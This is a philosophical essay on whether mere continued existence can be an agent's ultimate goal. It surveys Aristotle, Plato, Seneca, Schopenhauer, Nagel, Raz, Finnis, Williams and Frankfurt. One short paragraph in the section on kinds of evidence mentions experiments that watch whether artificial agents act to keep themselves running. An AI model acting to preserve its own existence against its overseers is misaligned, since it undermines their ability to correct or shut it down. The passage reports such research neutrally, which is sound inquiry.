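# Continued Existence as an Ultimate Goal

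## What it means to want existence for its own sake

An agent has continued existence as its ultimate goal when it wants to go on existing for its own sake and puts that above everything else it wants. An agent is anything that acts to bring about what it wants, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps an organisation or a machine. People who want to live usually want many other things too, and most of the time these wants go together, since nobody can raise a child or finish a book without being alive. Philosophers disagree about which of these wants depends on the other. Many think that life matters because of what it makes possible. On the existence-first view, continued existence is, or should be, the ultimate end, and other things matter to the extent that they serve it.

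A woman of seventy, asked why she wants to live another year, might mention her granddaughter's wedding in June and the garden she has just replanted. Or she might say that she simply wants to go on. In the first answer, she wants to live for the sake of other things. In the second, she is either giving no reason or giving being alive as her reason, and it is hard for others to tell which. People who give the second answer also tend to change it when questioned. An answer on the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers makes this point, saying that as soon as we feel tempted to call just being alive a good state, we are likely to start talking about the prospect of pleasure or the pursuit of goals.

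Some people do seem to want only to keep living. In *Longevity*, the philosopher MacLean (2024) describes his mother at eighty-five, when she had Alzheimer's disease. She dismissed any plan more than six months ahead as irrelevant, yet she exercised, ate carefully and took her medication every day. MacLean calls this a "raw desire" to live and distinguishes it from an interest in living, which a person has when the desire is reasonable. Her case is suggestive but not clear-cut, because she was mostly cheerful and liked company and walks, so she may have wanted to live for those pleasures.

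### Means, ends and mere existence

An agent wants a means because it leads to something else, and wants a final end for its own sake, not only as a means. Aristotle gives the classic argument that there must be final ends in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something further, the series would never stop, and our desire would be "empty and vain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reasons the same way by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them, but eventually the only honest answer is that something just is good.

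This argument shows only that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, and different chains may stop in different places. Aristotle allows for this. He writes that if there is one final end, it is the good we are looking for, and if there are several, the most final of them is. In his ranking, we want wealth and flutes for the sake of other things, and honour, pleasure and reason both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. We always want happiness for itself and never for anything else, which makes it "final without qualification".

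An agent's ultimate end is either its only final end or the one that outranks all its others. The two cases lead to different behaviour. A woman choosing between two equally safe jobs, one dull and one absorbing, has no reason to prefer either if existence is her only final end. If existence is the highest of several final ends, the others can give her a reason to take the absorbing job.

Philosophers often say "intrinsic value" where "final value" would be more exact. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) explains that something has final value if it is valuable as an end, and intrinsic value, in the usage that goes back to G. E. Moore, if its value depends on its internal properties. The distinction matters for survival because a person may want her own existence for its own sake precisely because it is hers, and being hers is arguably a relation rather than an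 internal property. The word "good" is also ambiguous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a villain's health may be good for the villain without being a good thing. The existence-first view concerns what an agent wants, or has reason to want, for itself, so it does not have to hold that the world is better for containing that agent.

Mere existence is an agent's continuing to exist, whatever its life contains. Valued ends are the things other than its own continuation that an agent wants for their own sake, such as knowledge, pleasure or another person's good. Lee's *The Neutrality of Life*, a paper on whether life itself has value, illustrates mere existence with an "empty life" of neutral experiences of gray, with no pleasure or pain, no desires, no knowledge and no friends. This description does not quite fit an agent that wants above all to exist, because such an agent has at least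 one desire, which is satisfied for as long as it lives. Whether that satisfaction is a good in the agent's life, in addition to being alive, depends on one's theory of what makes a life go well.

It is also unclear how much of an agent has to continue. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) thinks that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling immediately into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. If so, people want their conscious life to continue, and biological survival alone is not enough. Continued existence could also be measured by the survival of the agent's body, the survival of its memory, or its chance of being alive on a given date, and each measure gives the agent a somewhat different goal.

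### Four claims about survival

Four claims come up again and again in this debate, and people who accept one often slide into another:

- Almost any goal requires that the agent survive long enough to pursue it.
- Living things have a drive to survive.
- Being alive is good in itself.
- Being alive is the highest good, or the only one.

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand held the strongest of these, that being alive is the ultimate value. *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (Moen, 2012) describes her view that friendship, prosperity and knowledge are valuable to an agent in proportion to how much they enhance that agent's life. Moen says her claim may mean either that life is the purpose of everything we value or that life is the standard by which we should choose. He accepts the second reading and rejects the first, because he thinks the purpose is happiness. A person could check every decision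 against its effect on her survival because she believes this is the surest way to be happy. She might behave just like someone who wanted only to survive.

The need to survive in order to pursue other goals does not show that survival is the ultimate goal, just as the need for a violin to play violin music does not show that the violin is better than the music. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a post hostile to Robert Nozick on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, reports a related argument he made against Rand. To get from "only living things have values" to "life is a value", one would have to suppose that having values is itself valuable and that whatever it requires is therefore valuable too. But nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got cancer, so the same reasoning would make having cancer valuable. One can try to revise the principle so that it includes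 life and excludes cancer, but the revision needs some justification other than the fact that values require life.

Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, shows that a philosopher can accept the need for survival without valuing it for its own sake. On his view, nothing can be good for a person who is not alive, and being alive is usually good, but the value of staying alive depends on what the life would contain. An encyclopedia entry quoted by the blog Check Your Premises argues that even if there could be no values without life, a believer could consistently treat her survival as a means to a life devoted to the glory of God. The claim that survival is needed is also limited to "almost any" goal because there are exceptions. For example, a father who wants his daughter to outlive him has a goal that his own death need not frustrate.

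The drive to survive is very widespread, but it is a fact about behaviour, and getting from it to a value takes another premise. MacLean mentions a mortally injured bird that struggles towards safety until it dies. He denies that the desire to live alone shows that living on would be good for the creature that has it, since "Darwinian pressures are not always sensitive to what is good for an individual." Rand supplies a further premise in *The Objectivist Ethics*, as the philosopher Michael Huemer reconstructs it in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, namely that anything an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for that entity. Moore would have replied that we can sensibly ask whether what a creature acts to keep is thereby good, and would have taken this as evidence that acting to keep something is different from its being good. Philosophers still dispute how much that argument proves.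 Even if Rand's premise is true, it does not establish that survival comes before other values. Animals also act to gain mates and to protect their young, and sometimes die doing so, so the premise makes those things values as well.

Nagel argues that being alive is good in itself. If we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, he says, what remains is "emphatically positive", though he allows that enough particular evils can perhaps outweigh this good. The American philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia, begins with life, consciousness and activity, and also includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A person can accept the whole list without valuing life above everything else on it.

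One example combines the weaker claims. The woman of seventy needs to be alive to see the wedding. She jumps back from a speeding car without thinking. She also thinks it good simply to be alive, even on days when nothing happens. Then her granddaughter's house catches fire, and she goes in, knowing that she will probably die. She could, without contradiction, be right about everything, including the ranking she acts on. A defender of the existence-first view can still say that she ranks things wrongly, but needs a further argument to show it, because her need to be alive, her reflexes and the goodness of her quiet days are all compatible with going in.

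### Living longer, never dying, not dying now

"Wanting to live" is also ambiguous about time. A person may want to live longer than she otherwise would, say to ninety, or she may want never to die. Or she may want not to die now, with no view about how long her life should be. MacLean's mother seems to have had only this last desire, since she did her exercises every day and took no interest in next year. Someone who cares above all about living longer has reason to accept an operation that carries a small risk of death today and promises ten more years, while someone who cares above all about not dying today has reason to refuse it.

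A desire to go on living also differs from a desire to have had a long life. MacLean retells a thought experiment by Joseph Raz in which a genie offers five more years to someone who will otherwise die within a week. In exchange, the genie would delete ten years of the person's past, including all the experiences and memories from those years. Raz expects that most people would accept, even though their lives would be shorter in total. MacLean cannot quite imagine losing the ten years and remaining himself, but he agrees with Raz that what people normally want is more future.

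Nagel thinks that more life is generally better because life, like most goods, "can be multiplied by time". Aristotle remarks, in an argument about whether goodness itself is eternal, that a white thing that lasts long is no whiter than one that perishes in a day. These views are compatible, since a longer life may contain more of a good without being better at any given moment.

The step from wanting not to die now to wanting never to die is harder. Nagel (1986), in *The view from nowhere*, takes it in a single sentence. Given a simple choice between another week and death in five minutes, he would always choose the week, and "by a version of mathematical induction" he concludes that he would be glad to live forever. Everything rests on the word "always". The induction goes through only if, after a hundred thousand weeks, life would still be such that he would choose one more. Someone who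 expects to tire of living can truthfully choose another week today and deny that she always will. There is also a practical difference between a choice that comes round every week and a single choice of endless life that she could never take back. (Nagel himself makes an exception for cases where dying would prevent a greater evil.)

According to *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams held that death is reasonably regarded as an evil, other things being equal, but that immortality would be intolerable. His argument relies on what he called categorical desires, which do not depend on assuming one will be alive and so can give a reason to live.

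### What "coherent" could mean

When people ask whether mere existence is a coherent ultimate goal, they may have any of three standards in mind.

A goal is intelligible if an agent could aim at it, meaning that something counts as achieving it and we can understand an action as done for its sake. The woman's shrug leaves open whether her goal is intelligible in this sense. We may understand her as she stands, or only because we assume, without noticing, that her life has pleasures in it.

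A goal is consistent if it gives an agent orderly preferences that guide its actions. The agent must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it must be able to use the goal to choose what to do in the situations it meets. This restricts the structure of the preferences, not their content, so wanting only to own as many buttons as possible could be a consistent goal. A goal can fail by being vague, as "survival" is until someone specifies whether it means not dying today or living as long as possible. An orderly goal can also give little guidance. An agent that cares only about surviving, for example, has no basis for choosing between equally safe options.

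A goal is defensible if it survives the agent's own reflection on the reasons for it. This standard is the most demanding of the three and the hardest to apply because, as Moen explains, we cannot justify an ultimate value by what it brings. We justify prosperity by pointing to the food and medicine it brings, but anything valued for that kind of reason is not an ultimate value. The woman's inability to give a further reason is therefore no special objection to her, since a person who lives for happiness also runs out of reasons.

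Reflection can still challenge a goal. One way, which Moore used, is to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether it would still be good. He used comparisons of this sort to argue against the view that only pleasure is good. That view implies that a world of pleasure alone is better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love and beauty, which he found absurd. Similarly, if existence is the only good, an empty life of eighty years and a day is better than a full life of eighty years. An agent could knowingly accept that result, but one that rejects it has learned that existence is not its only final end, though it might still be its highest.

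### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Much of the material on this question is philosophical argument, which is good at showing where one claim does not follow from another and what a view commits its holder to. It is weaker when it relies, as it often does, on judgements about imaginary cases. Biology can explain why living things behave as if survival mattered and when they sacrifice it. These explanations bear on where the desire to live comes from and whether any creature is built to put survival first, but they do not establish how goods should be ranked.

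Formal models make a view precise. Lee asks anyone who thinks life itself is good how the value of life itself, λ, depends on a life's length, τ. The obvious answer, that it grows in proportion, means that for any life L, λ(L) = a × τ(L), where a is a positive constant. This implies that an empty life that never ends has infinite value and is better than any excellent life of finite length and finite value. That consequence is an objection only if we judge the excellent life to be better, and the algebra doesn't establish that judgement.

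Stories about people who cannot die, or who give up everything to avoid dying, can help us imagine these possibilities and what might go wrong. But writers choose the endings, so a miserable immortal in a novel is no evidence of how often immortals would be miserable. Surveys and patients' decisions show how actual people weigh survival against comfort, independence or other people's lives. They can disprove a sweeping claim such as "everyone wants to live as long as possible", but they don't show whether those people had good reasons for their choices.

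Researchers can sometimes set an artificial agent's goal themselves and then watch whether the agent acts to keep itself running. The results are hard to interpret because, in most situations, an agent that protects its existence to serve some other goal will do the same thing as an agent that wants to exist for its own sake.

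## Living and living well

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether being alive is worth anything apart from what a life contains. The Greek and Roman writers who began the argument usually contrasted living with living well.

### Plato: Crito and Callicles

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Crito says that the money is ready, that friends in Thessaly will take Socrates in, and that he has children to bring up. Socrates asks whether life is still worth having if we follow ignorant advice and ruin our bodies, and Crito says it isn't. Socrates then gets him to agree that the part of us that justice improves and injustice damages is worth more than the body, so a life with that part ruined is not worth having either. Socrates grants that the many can kill us, but says the old principle still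 stands that "not life, but a good life, is to be chiefly valued", and that a good life is a just one. So he will escape only if escaping is right, and the prospect of dying "must not be allowed to enter into the calculation".

The word "chiefly" leaves room for life to have some value of its own. But Socrates gives justice absolute priority over survival, so no amount of extra life could make up for doing wrong. Someone whose ultimate end is her own existence ranks survival above justice. Crito accepts the early steps of the argument, though he might have objected to them. Many people with badly damaged bodies think their lives well worth having, and patients disagree about which conditions, if any, are worse than death.

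Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, puts up more resistance in Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates asks him whether a man should aim to live as long as possible and practise the arts that keep him out of danger, such as the rhetoric that saves people in the law courts. Callicles says yes, but he doesn't admire other arts that save lives. He sees nothing grand in swimming. Socrates points out that a ship's pilot brings people home safely with their children and goods, yet charges only about two obols for the trip from Aegina and doesn't put on airs. An engineer sometimes saves whole cities, but Callicles wouldn't let his daughter marry an engineer's son.

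If staying alive mattered most, Callicles ought to admire the people who are best at keeping others alive. He looks down on them, so he must care more about something else, probably standing or power. This is a good argument against Callicles, but someone who really did put survival first could accept it and start admiring swimmers and engineers.

Socrates has another argument, which would count against her too. He says the pilot is modest because he can't tell which passengers he benefited by saving them and which he harmed. According to Socrates, a man with a severe and incurable disease is wretched because he didn't drown, and a man with a diseased soul is no better off for being saved, "since he must needs live ill". If this is right, survival is sometimes bad for the survivor. But the argument depends on the claim that vice harms the vicious man himself, which Callicles and Socrates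 have been disputing all along.

### Aristotle on people who want only to live

In *Politics*, Aristotle uses the contrast between living and living well to explain why states exist. Families form to meet daily needs, families join into villages, and several villages make a state, which begins in "the bare needs of life" and continues for the sake of a good life. Callicles could therefore be right that people seek safety first but wrong to infer that it matters most, since people often start something for one reason and continue it for another.

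Aristotle returns to the contrast when he discusses money. A household needs only as much property as a good life requires, yet people who trade for coin go on piling it up. Aristotle says that they are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well", and that because their desires have no limit, they want the means without limit too. This may be because someone who wants only to go on living can always imagine a famine long enough to use up his grain, while someone storing it for a good life eventually has all he needs.

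Aristotle himself, though, says that people pursue ends without limit and that only means have limits. Doctors, for example, set no limit to the health they aim at. A hoarder whose end was living might have chosen the wrong end, but he would not be reasoning badly by refusing to stop accumulating money. Aristotle adds that people who aim at a good life but look for it in bodily pleasure become just as absorbed in getting money, so endless accumulation is a poor sign that someone cares only about staying alive.

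In Book III of the same work, Aristotle allows that there may be something fine in mere life, as long as its hardships are not too great. He observes that people cling to life through severe misfortune, as if it had a natural sweetness.

### Seneca against Maecenas

The Roman Stoic Seneca writes in Letter 70 of *Moral Letters to Lucilius* that "mere living is not a good, but living well", and that a wise man lives as long as he should, which may be less than he could. He despises a man from Rhodes whom a tyrant kept in a cage and fed like an animal. When someone advised the Rhodian to end his life, he replied that a man may hope for anything while he is alive. Seneca answers that some things are not worth enduring to stay alive. But the Rhodian put up with the cage because he might one day get out. He wanted to live for the sake of what might come, which makes him a poor example of someone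 who values mere existence.

In Letter 77, Seneca quotes with approval a Stoic friend who told a sick man that living is no great matter, since all slaves and animals do it. That life is common is weak evidence that it matters little, because common things can still be valuable. Most people have sight, for example, and would be very sorry to lose it.

In Letter 101, Seneca quotes a poem in which the Roman statesman Maecenas says he will accept a palsied hand, a lame foot, a hump, rattling teeth and even crucifixion: "All is well, if my life remains." This is about as plain a statement of the existence-first view as possible, though it comes from a poem, and Seneca quotes it in order to attack it.

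Seneca asks whether anyone would rather waste away in pain, dying limb by limb, than die once and for all. Maecenas has just said that he would, so the question may embarrass him but does not refute him. Seneca also says that Maecenas only delays his death. But medicine also only delays death, and someone who values the extra time still gains it.

Seneca's argument is better when he turns to what such a man would do to other people. He says many have been ready to betray their friends, or to hand over their own children to be debased, in order to live longer. If Maecenas ranks continued life above everything else, he would give up any friend for it. He might refuse a particular betrayal because revenge would shorten his life, but he could not refuse it for the friend's sake. A mother who would not hand over her child to gain another year therefore ranks some end above survival. Seneca has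 no further argument against a mother who would, and can only call her debased, as he calls Maecenas's prayer.

Seneca also thinks the craving for life comes from living on hope. People who do so always find their lives unfinished and want more time, whereas someone who puts the finishing touches to his life every day is never short of it. This may be true of the ambitious Romans he knew, but it doesn't fit MacLean's mother, who dismissed every plan more than six months ahead and still exercised daily to stay alive. Seneca adds that for a well-balanced mind a day is no different from eternity. That claim goes much further than the contrast between living and living well, because it implies that a longer good life is no better than a shorter one. A reader can agree that length alone is worth nothing and still prefer forty good years to four.

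### Schopenhauer's argument from boredom

Most of what the ancient writers say concerns ranking. They put living below living well, and apart from Seneca's flat denial that mere living is a good, they leave open whether it has some small value. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1851), in *On the Vanity of Existence*, tries to show that it has none. His argument has four steps:

1. If existence had positive value in itself, merely existing would satisfy us.
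2. If merely existing satisfied us, there would be no such thing as boredom.
3. There is such a thing as boredom.
4. So existence has no positive value in itself.

Schopenhauer accepts that people often enjoy being alive, but he attributes this to what they are doing at the time. Usually they are striving for something. The difficulties in the way make the goal look as if it would satisfy them, and the illusion fades when they reach it. Even sensual pleasure, he says, is a kind of striving that stops once it reaches its goal. At other times they are engaged in purely intellectual activity, which in his view means stepping outside life and watching it "like spectators at a play". When they have neither a goal nor something to think about, they get bored, and boredom, on his account, is how the emptiness of existence feels. Philosophy Now's *What Is Life Worth* says that if he were wrong, we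 would instead be "savouring the buzz of is-ness".

The problem with the first step is that something can be good in itself and still not be enough. A dinner of plain bread, for example, is still food, though it leaves most people wanting something else. Let v be the value of an hour of bare existence, and let s be the value an hour must have to satisfy us. Boredom shows at most that v is less than s. Schopenhauer needs to show that v is zero or less, and boredom doesn't rule out a value between zero and s.

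Boredom is unpleasant, so a bored hour is not an hour of bare existence either. If someone finds such an hour worse than nothing, this may be because the unpleasantness outweighs the small good of being conscious. A passenger who takes a sleeping pill for a long flight apparently prefers no experience to a dull one, though she may just want to be rested when she lands. Even if she does prefer no experience, her choice doesn't show whether being awake would have had no value or a little value that the boredom outweighed.

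The evidence is also open to doubt. Some people seem content to sit in the sun for an hour without striving for anything or thinking hard. Schopenhauer could reply that they too are spectators. But they are still alive, and if all quiet contentment counts as stepping outside life, it is hard to say what would show that someone had enjoyed merely existing.

Boredom does support a more modest conclusion. Suppose a woman wanted nothing for its own sake except to exist. Sitting at home, alive and in no danger, she might worry about next year, but she would have no reason to wish the afternoon more interesting. A bored woman does wish this. So for creatures that get bored, existence is not the only final end. It could still be the highest. Nearly everyone who is bored on a Sunday afternoon would rather stay bored than die, though they may be thinking of Monday. (Williams's claim that an endless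 life would become unbearably tedious is a different one, about what happens when good things run out.)

Schopenhauer also held that it is better not to exist than to exist. The boredom argument does not support this, since a life worth nothing would be no worse than no life at all. *Striving as Suffering*, a paper on his pessimism, reconstructs one of his main arguments for the view, which is that suffering is the fundamental component of human experience, so existence contains significantly more bad feeling than good, and not existing is preferable. In *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, Simmons sets out a separate argument of Schopenhauer's, that a life is worth living only if it contains no uncompensated evils, and that every human life contains some. Because both arguments concern what lives contain, neither would count against a life with nothing bad in it, and neither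 establishes whether existence itself has any value.

### Nagel on experience and the coma

In *Death*, Nagel takes the opposite view from Schopenhauer. He thinks experience has positive value apart from its good and bad contents, so he concludes that a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it are plentiful and the good things are too few to outweigh them. Suppose the pleasures and successes of someone's year add 30 to its value and the pains and failures subtract 40. On those figures alone, she would have been better off without the year. If experience itself adds 20, the year was worth having.

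On this view, a bored person has something good that is too slight to occupy her. Nagel doesn't prove this. He reports a judgement and expects readers to share it, but it is hard for them to be sure they have removed everything he asks them to remove. Someone who tries to imagine an ordinary morning without anything pleasant or unpleasant may leave in the light through the window, or the mild interest of hearing the neighbours, and so find what remains pleasant.

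Nagel also says that perception, desire, activity and thought are so general that they make up human life, and that people widely regard them as great benefits even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. If these are what remains after the subtraction, then wanting to live for its own sake, in Nagel's sense, means wanting to perceive, desire, act and think, which is considerably more than wanting merely to exist. One could even call these activities valued ends and say that people want to live in order to engage in them.

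His comparison of immediate death with a twenty-year coma that ends in death shows the limit of this view. The person has no experiences after today in either case, so the only difference for her is how long her body survives. If she is indifferent between the two, she gives no value to twenty years of bodily survival. The comparison is a cleaner test than boredom, which always involves some unpleasant experience. It also rules out one version of the existence-first view for anyone who shares the indifference, since a person whose ultimate end was the survival of her body would prefer the coma.

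Nagel thinks almost everyone would be indifferent, but he did not survey people. Some might choose the coma because doctors make mistakes, or because their families would want time to say goodbye. Neither reason counts against him, because the first depends on a chance of waking, which he has excluded, and the second concerns the good of other people. But a person who thinks every human life is sacred might choose the coma for its own sake, and she would disagree with him.

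The comparison also doesn't show whether consciousness is worth having when it contains nothing good. To test that, we would have to compare the coma with twenty years awake in something like Lee's empty life, with its neutral experiences of gray. Nagel has to say the gray years are better, provided they contain enough to count as experience in his sense. It is much less clear that almost everyone would agree with him here.

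### Raz and Finnis

Raz would give the gray years no value. He calls life a precondition of goods, which need not itself be good and can make bad things possible too. Raz can still explain why nearly everyone wants to stay alive, because nearly everyone can expect some good things if they do. He can also explain why Maecenas seems to be making a mistake, because Maecenas wants to keep the precondition after asking for a life in which hardly anything good could happen to him.

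The legal philosopher John Finnis disagrees. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. By "life" he means vitality in general, including health. For Finnis, a good is basic if it gives someone a reason to act that needs no further reason. He thinks we grasp directly that life is such a good when we consider what makes sense of things people do, such as the efforts of a man overboard to stay afloat, or a famine relief expedition. He does not infer it from the fact that creatures struggle to survive.

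Finnis and Raz would both expect a passer-by to pull a stranger out of a river. The passer-by doesn't ask whether the stranger's life is going well, and we would think it odd if she did, which seems at first to favour Finnis. But Raz can easily explain why she doesn't ask. She has no time, it is not her place to judge, and most people's lives contain enough good to be worth saving.

Finnis's and Raz's views differ on patients who will never regain consciousness. Finnis holds that such a patient's bodily life is still a good for the patient, though in a badly impaired form. Raz's view gives us no reason to think so, and Nagel's coma comparison suggests that almost nobody would want such a life for its own sake. Finnis can fairly answer that what is good for people is a separate question from what they would want, but he then needs some other way to persuade people who have considered the case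 and see nothing good in the extra twenty years.

Even Finnis, who comes closest of these writers to valuing mere existence, does not make life the only end, or the highest. He says that the seven basic goods are equally fundamental and that no common measure can rank them. Whichever good a person is concentrating on can seem the most important, as life will to someone who is drowning and knowledge may to a scholar. Finnis accepts that people can reasonably give one good a larger place in their own lives, so a doctor might spend hers on saving life and have little time for music. But he forbids arbitrarily treating any of the goods as worthless, and an agent that cared only about its own existence would treat the other six that way.

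Finnis's rule for protecting life also does not tell people to live as long as possible. He says that we must never choose to destroy a basic good directly, which rules out the suicides that Seneca praises, but he allows people to accept death as a side effect of doing something else worthwhile. The woman of seventy who runs into her granddaughter's burning house knows that she will probably die, but she is choosing to save the girl, not to die. Finnis can therefore say both that her life was good in itself and that she was right to go in.

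## Whether the desire to live can support itself

Someone who says she just wants to go on living may be giving a good reason to do so, or she may be reporting an urge that gives her no reason unless she also wants something else. Bernard Williams leaned towards the second view in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay discussed mostly for its claim that endless life would become tedious. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher who wrote about the will and what people care about, thought Williams had reversed the relation between wanting to live and wanting other things.

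### Williams's argument for categorical desires

Williams wants to explain why it is reasonable to regard death as an evil. The part of his argument that matters here goes roughly like this:

1. If a person wants something, then to that extent she has a reason to resist whatever would prevent her from getting it.
2. Death would prevent her from getting many of the things she wants, so those desires seem to give her a reason to resist it.
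3. Some of her desires are conditional, meaning that she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. These cannot settle whether to go on living.
4. A person who expects something terrible can weigh up whether to go on living, and decide to go on.
5. The desire that moves her to go on settles whether she will be alive, so it cannot depend on the assumption that she will be.
6. So she has at least one desire that is not conditional, which Williams calls a categorical desire.

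Hunger is an example of what Williams means by a conditional desire. A woman wants to eat when she is hungry, but if she dies she will not be hungry, so she will not miss the food. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which would be an odd reason to struggle to reach ninety. *Williams on immortality*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, distinguishes conditional desires from others by asking what would satisfy them. Someone with an itch is as happy for it to go away as to scratch it, but a woman who wants to finish her novel would not think a pill that removed the desire was just as good as finishing.

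People can want the same thing with either sort of desire. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin borrows the philosopher Connie Rosati's example of finishing a book. One writer wants to live long enough to finish, while another only hopes to finish by spring if she is still alive.

A categorical desire gives someone a reason to live only if her being alive would help to satisfy it. The father's wish that his daughter should outlive him gives him no such reason, because it could come true even if he died tonight.

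People can also decide to go on living for reasons unrelated to what their future holds. Someone who believes that suicide is a sin may stay alive only to avoid committing it. Her wish not to sin is not conditional on her being alive, so it is categorical and Williams's conclusion holds for her. But she could have this wish with nothing to live for.

### The bare desire to stay alive

Williams then asks whether this categorical desire could be, at minimum, just the desire to stay alive. The desire to stay alive is categorical by the test in the course notes, because dying would end it without satisfying it. It could not be conditional either, since there is no point in wanting to be alive on the assumption that one will be. Williams nevertheless answers his question with "perhaps 'no'".

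He thinks people need an instinctive drive to keep themselves alive, and that humanity would wither if the drive were no stronger than the reasons people can see for living. But when someone has stopped to ask whether to go on and is trying to work out the answer, he says, the desire to stay alive has to "be sustained or filled out by some desire for something else".

The other thing she wants may be only that new desires will come along and that she will satisfy them. In a later paper, which Gorman quotes, Williams says that people usually have a network of projects, meaning ambitions and commitments such as bringing up a child, and that when one of them fails, "the mere hope of other things" may keep a person going. So almost anyone who is curious about next week has what Williams asks for. He is doubtful only about a person who asks whether to go on living and treats her wish to be alive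 as a sufficient answer, when she wants nothing else from the future, not even to have new desires.

Williams gives little argument for this. He may be thinking that a person who asks whether to go on living is asking whether to act on her desire to live. If she answers that she wants to live, she only restates the desire she is questioning and gives it no support.

This would be a good point if she doubted that the desire deserved any weight at all, but most people in her position are unsure how much it matters compared with their other desires. Suppose a woman learns that her illness will kill her after two painful years. She is trying to find out whether living those years matters more to her than avoiding the pain. She would count her dislike of pain without asking what supports it. It is not clear why she should treat her desire to live differently.

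### Frankfurt's reply

Harry Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, denies that we love things because we have noticed how valuable they are. He says he loved his children before he knew much about them, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. If they turned out to be wicked, he might regret loving them, but he suspects he would go on doing so. He thinks life is valuable to us in the same way. We treat the fact that something will help us survive as a reason for doing it, normally because "we are innately constituted to love living", presumably as a result of natural selection, rather than because we have judged our lives or our plans to be worth much.

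Williams wrote that without projects it is unclear why a person should go on at all. Frankfurt (2005), in *Getting It Right*, replies that "Williams has it backward". He says Williams's claim is true only of seriously depressed people, who need something to push them from one day into the next. In his view, other people go on as a matter of course, and they look for worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

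Frankfurt does not think that loving life requires enjoying it. Many people put up with a great deal of suffering just to stay alive. Some are so miserable that they want to die, but he says this shows only that they hate the misery and would rather end it than their lives if they could. This is probably true of many of them. But his explanation does not cover an old woman who is in no pain, says that she has had enough, and declines treatment for pneumonia. Frankfurt could say that her love of life has faded, but that would contradict his claim that the desire to live is universal.

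Frankfurt supports his view by observing that when we hear a man has fought off an attacker, we do not ask whether he had any projects before agreeing that he had a reason to fight. But we may not ask because we assume he had some, and he would want to avoid being injured anyway. A better test would be a man who wants nothing from the future, smells gas in his bedroom, and knows that it would kill him painlessly in his sleep. He gets up and opens the window. Frankfurt would say that the man had a reason to do so. Williams need not criticise the man either, since Williams values the drive that made him get up. They disagree only if the man stops to ask himself whether to open the window.

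Both philosophers think that people rarely get as far as asking why they should go on living. Williams says that the question of whether life is desirable "gets by far its best answer in never being asked at all" (quoted in Bagnoli, *The Predicament of Temporality*, 2025). According to Frankfurt, we ask for reasons to stay alive only when our urge to live has drastically weakened. But the woman facing two painful years may love living as much as ever and be asking because of the pain. For someone like her, it matters which philosopher is right. Frankfurt would let her give her love of living its full weight, whether or not she had anything to do in those two years.

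There are examples of the intention to live coming before projects, and of the reverse. People who retire often look for something to do with the years they expect to have, which fits Frankfurt's view. Williams's view fits the case of a man who drinks heavily and drives too fast but may start looking after himself when he becomes a father. Frankfurt claims only that our interest in living does not commonly depend on projects, so one case like the father's doesn't refute him, and neither philosopher has figures on how common such cases are.

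Even if Frankfurt is right that the desire to live needs no support, it doesn't follow that this desire comes first. He calls self-preservation perhaps "the most commanding" of our final ends, but he allows that a person may have a better reason to do something else, or entirely convincing reasons to prefer to die. He also considers other concerns just as primitive, including avoiding crippling injury, keeping some contact with other people, and being free of chronic suffering and endless boredom.

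### Why music may stand alone if life may not

Williams accepts some desires without further support. A woman may want to live so that she can keep playing the cello, and she may have no further purpose in playing it. Williams would not insist on one. But if she says only that she wants to live, he thinks something is missing.

One possible difference is that the cellist can say more about the cello than about merely existing. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, points out that people's reasons for caring about something need not amount to a proof. A person can describe what he finds satisfying in his work or his family, and someone who asks for his reasons may just want to understand why he cares. The cellist can talk about the low notes, or about what it is like to play in a quartet. It is hard to think of anything similar to say about merely existing. If she talks about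 waking up and hearing the street, she is describing perception, which Nagel counts as part of what makes life good, but a person in a coma exists without it.

This seems to be the best defence of Williams, but it works only against wanting mere existence, because there is plenty to say about being awake and noticing things. It also shows only that the desire is hard to understand. The desire could still give a reason, just as people can have reason to listen to a tune without being able to say what they like about it.

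Gorman suggests that categorical desires are whatever fills the blank in "I want to stay alive so that I can ...". The desire to stay alive can't fill that blank. But the formula assumes that a person wants to stay alive for the sake of something else, which is the point in dispute. A cellist who plays for its own sake would also have nothing to put in the blank in "I want to play the cello so that I can ...".

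A person can also feel that a desire is not really his own. A sick man who has decided that it would be better to die may be annoyed to find himself fighting for breath. His urge to live is strong, but he doesn't endorse it, so it seems a poor reason for him to go on living. Similarly, a woman whose parents forced her to learn the cello may feel guilty when she hasn't practised, and resent the guilt.

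Mitchell-Yellin argues from cases of this kind that no desire can do what Williams wants categorical desires to do. If we can ask about any desire whether the person identifies with it, pointing to a further desire doesn't help, because we can ask the same about that one. So if this is the problem with the bare desire to live, adding a desire for something else doesn't solve it.

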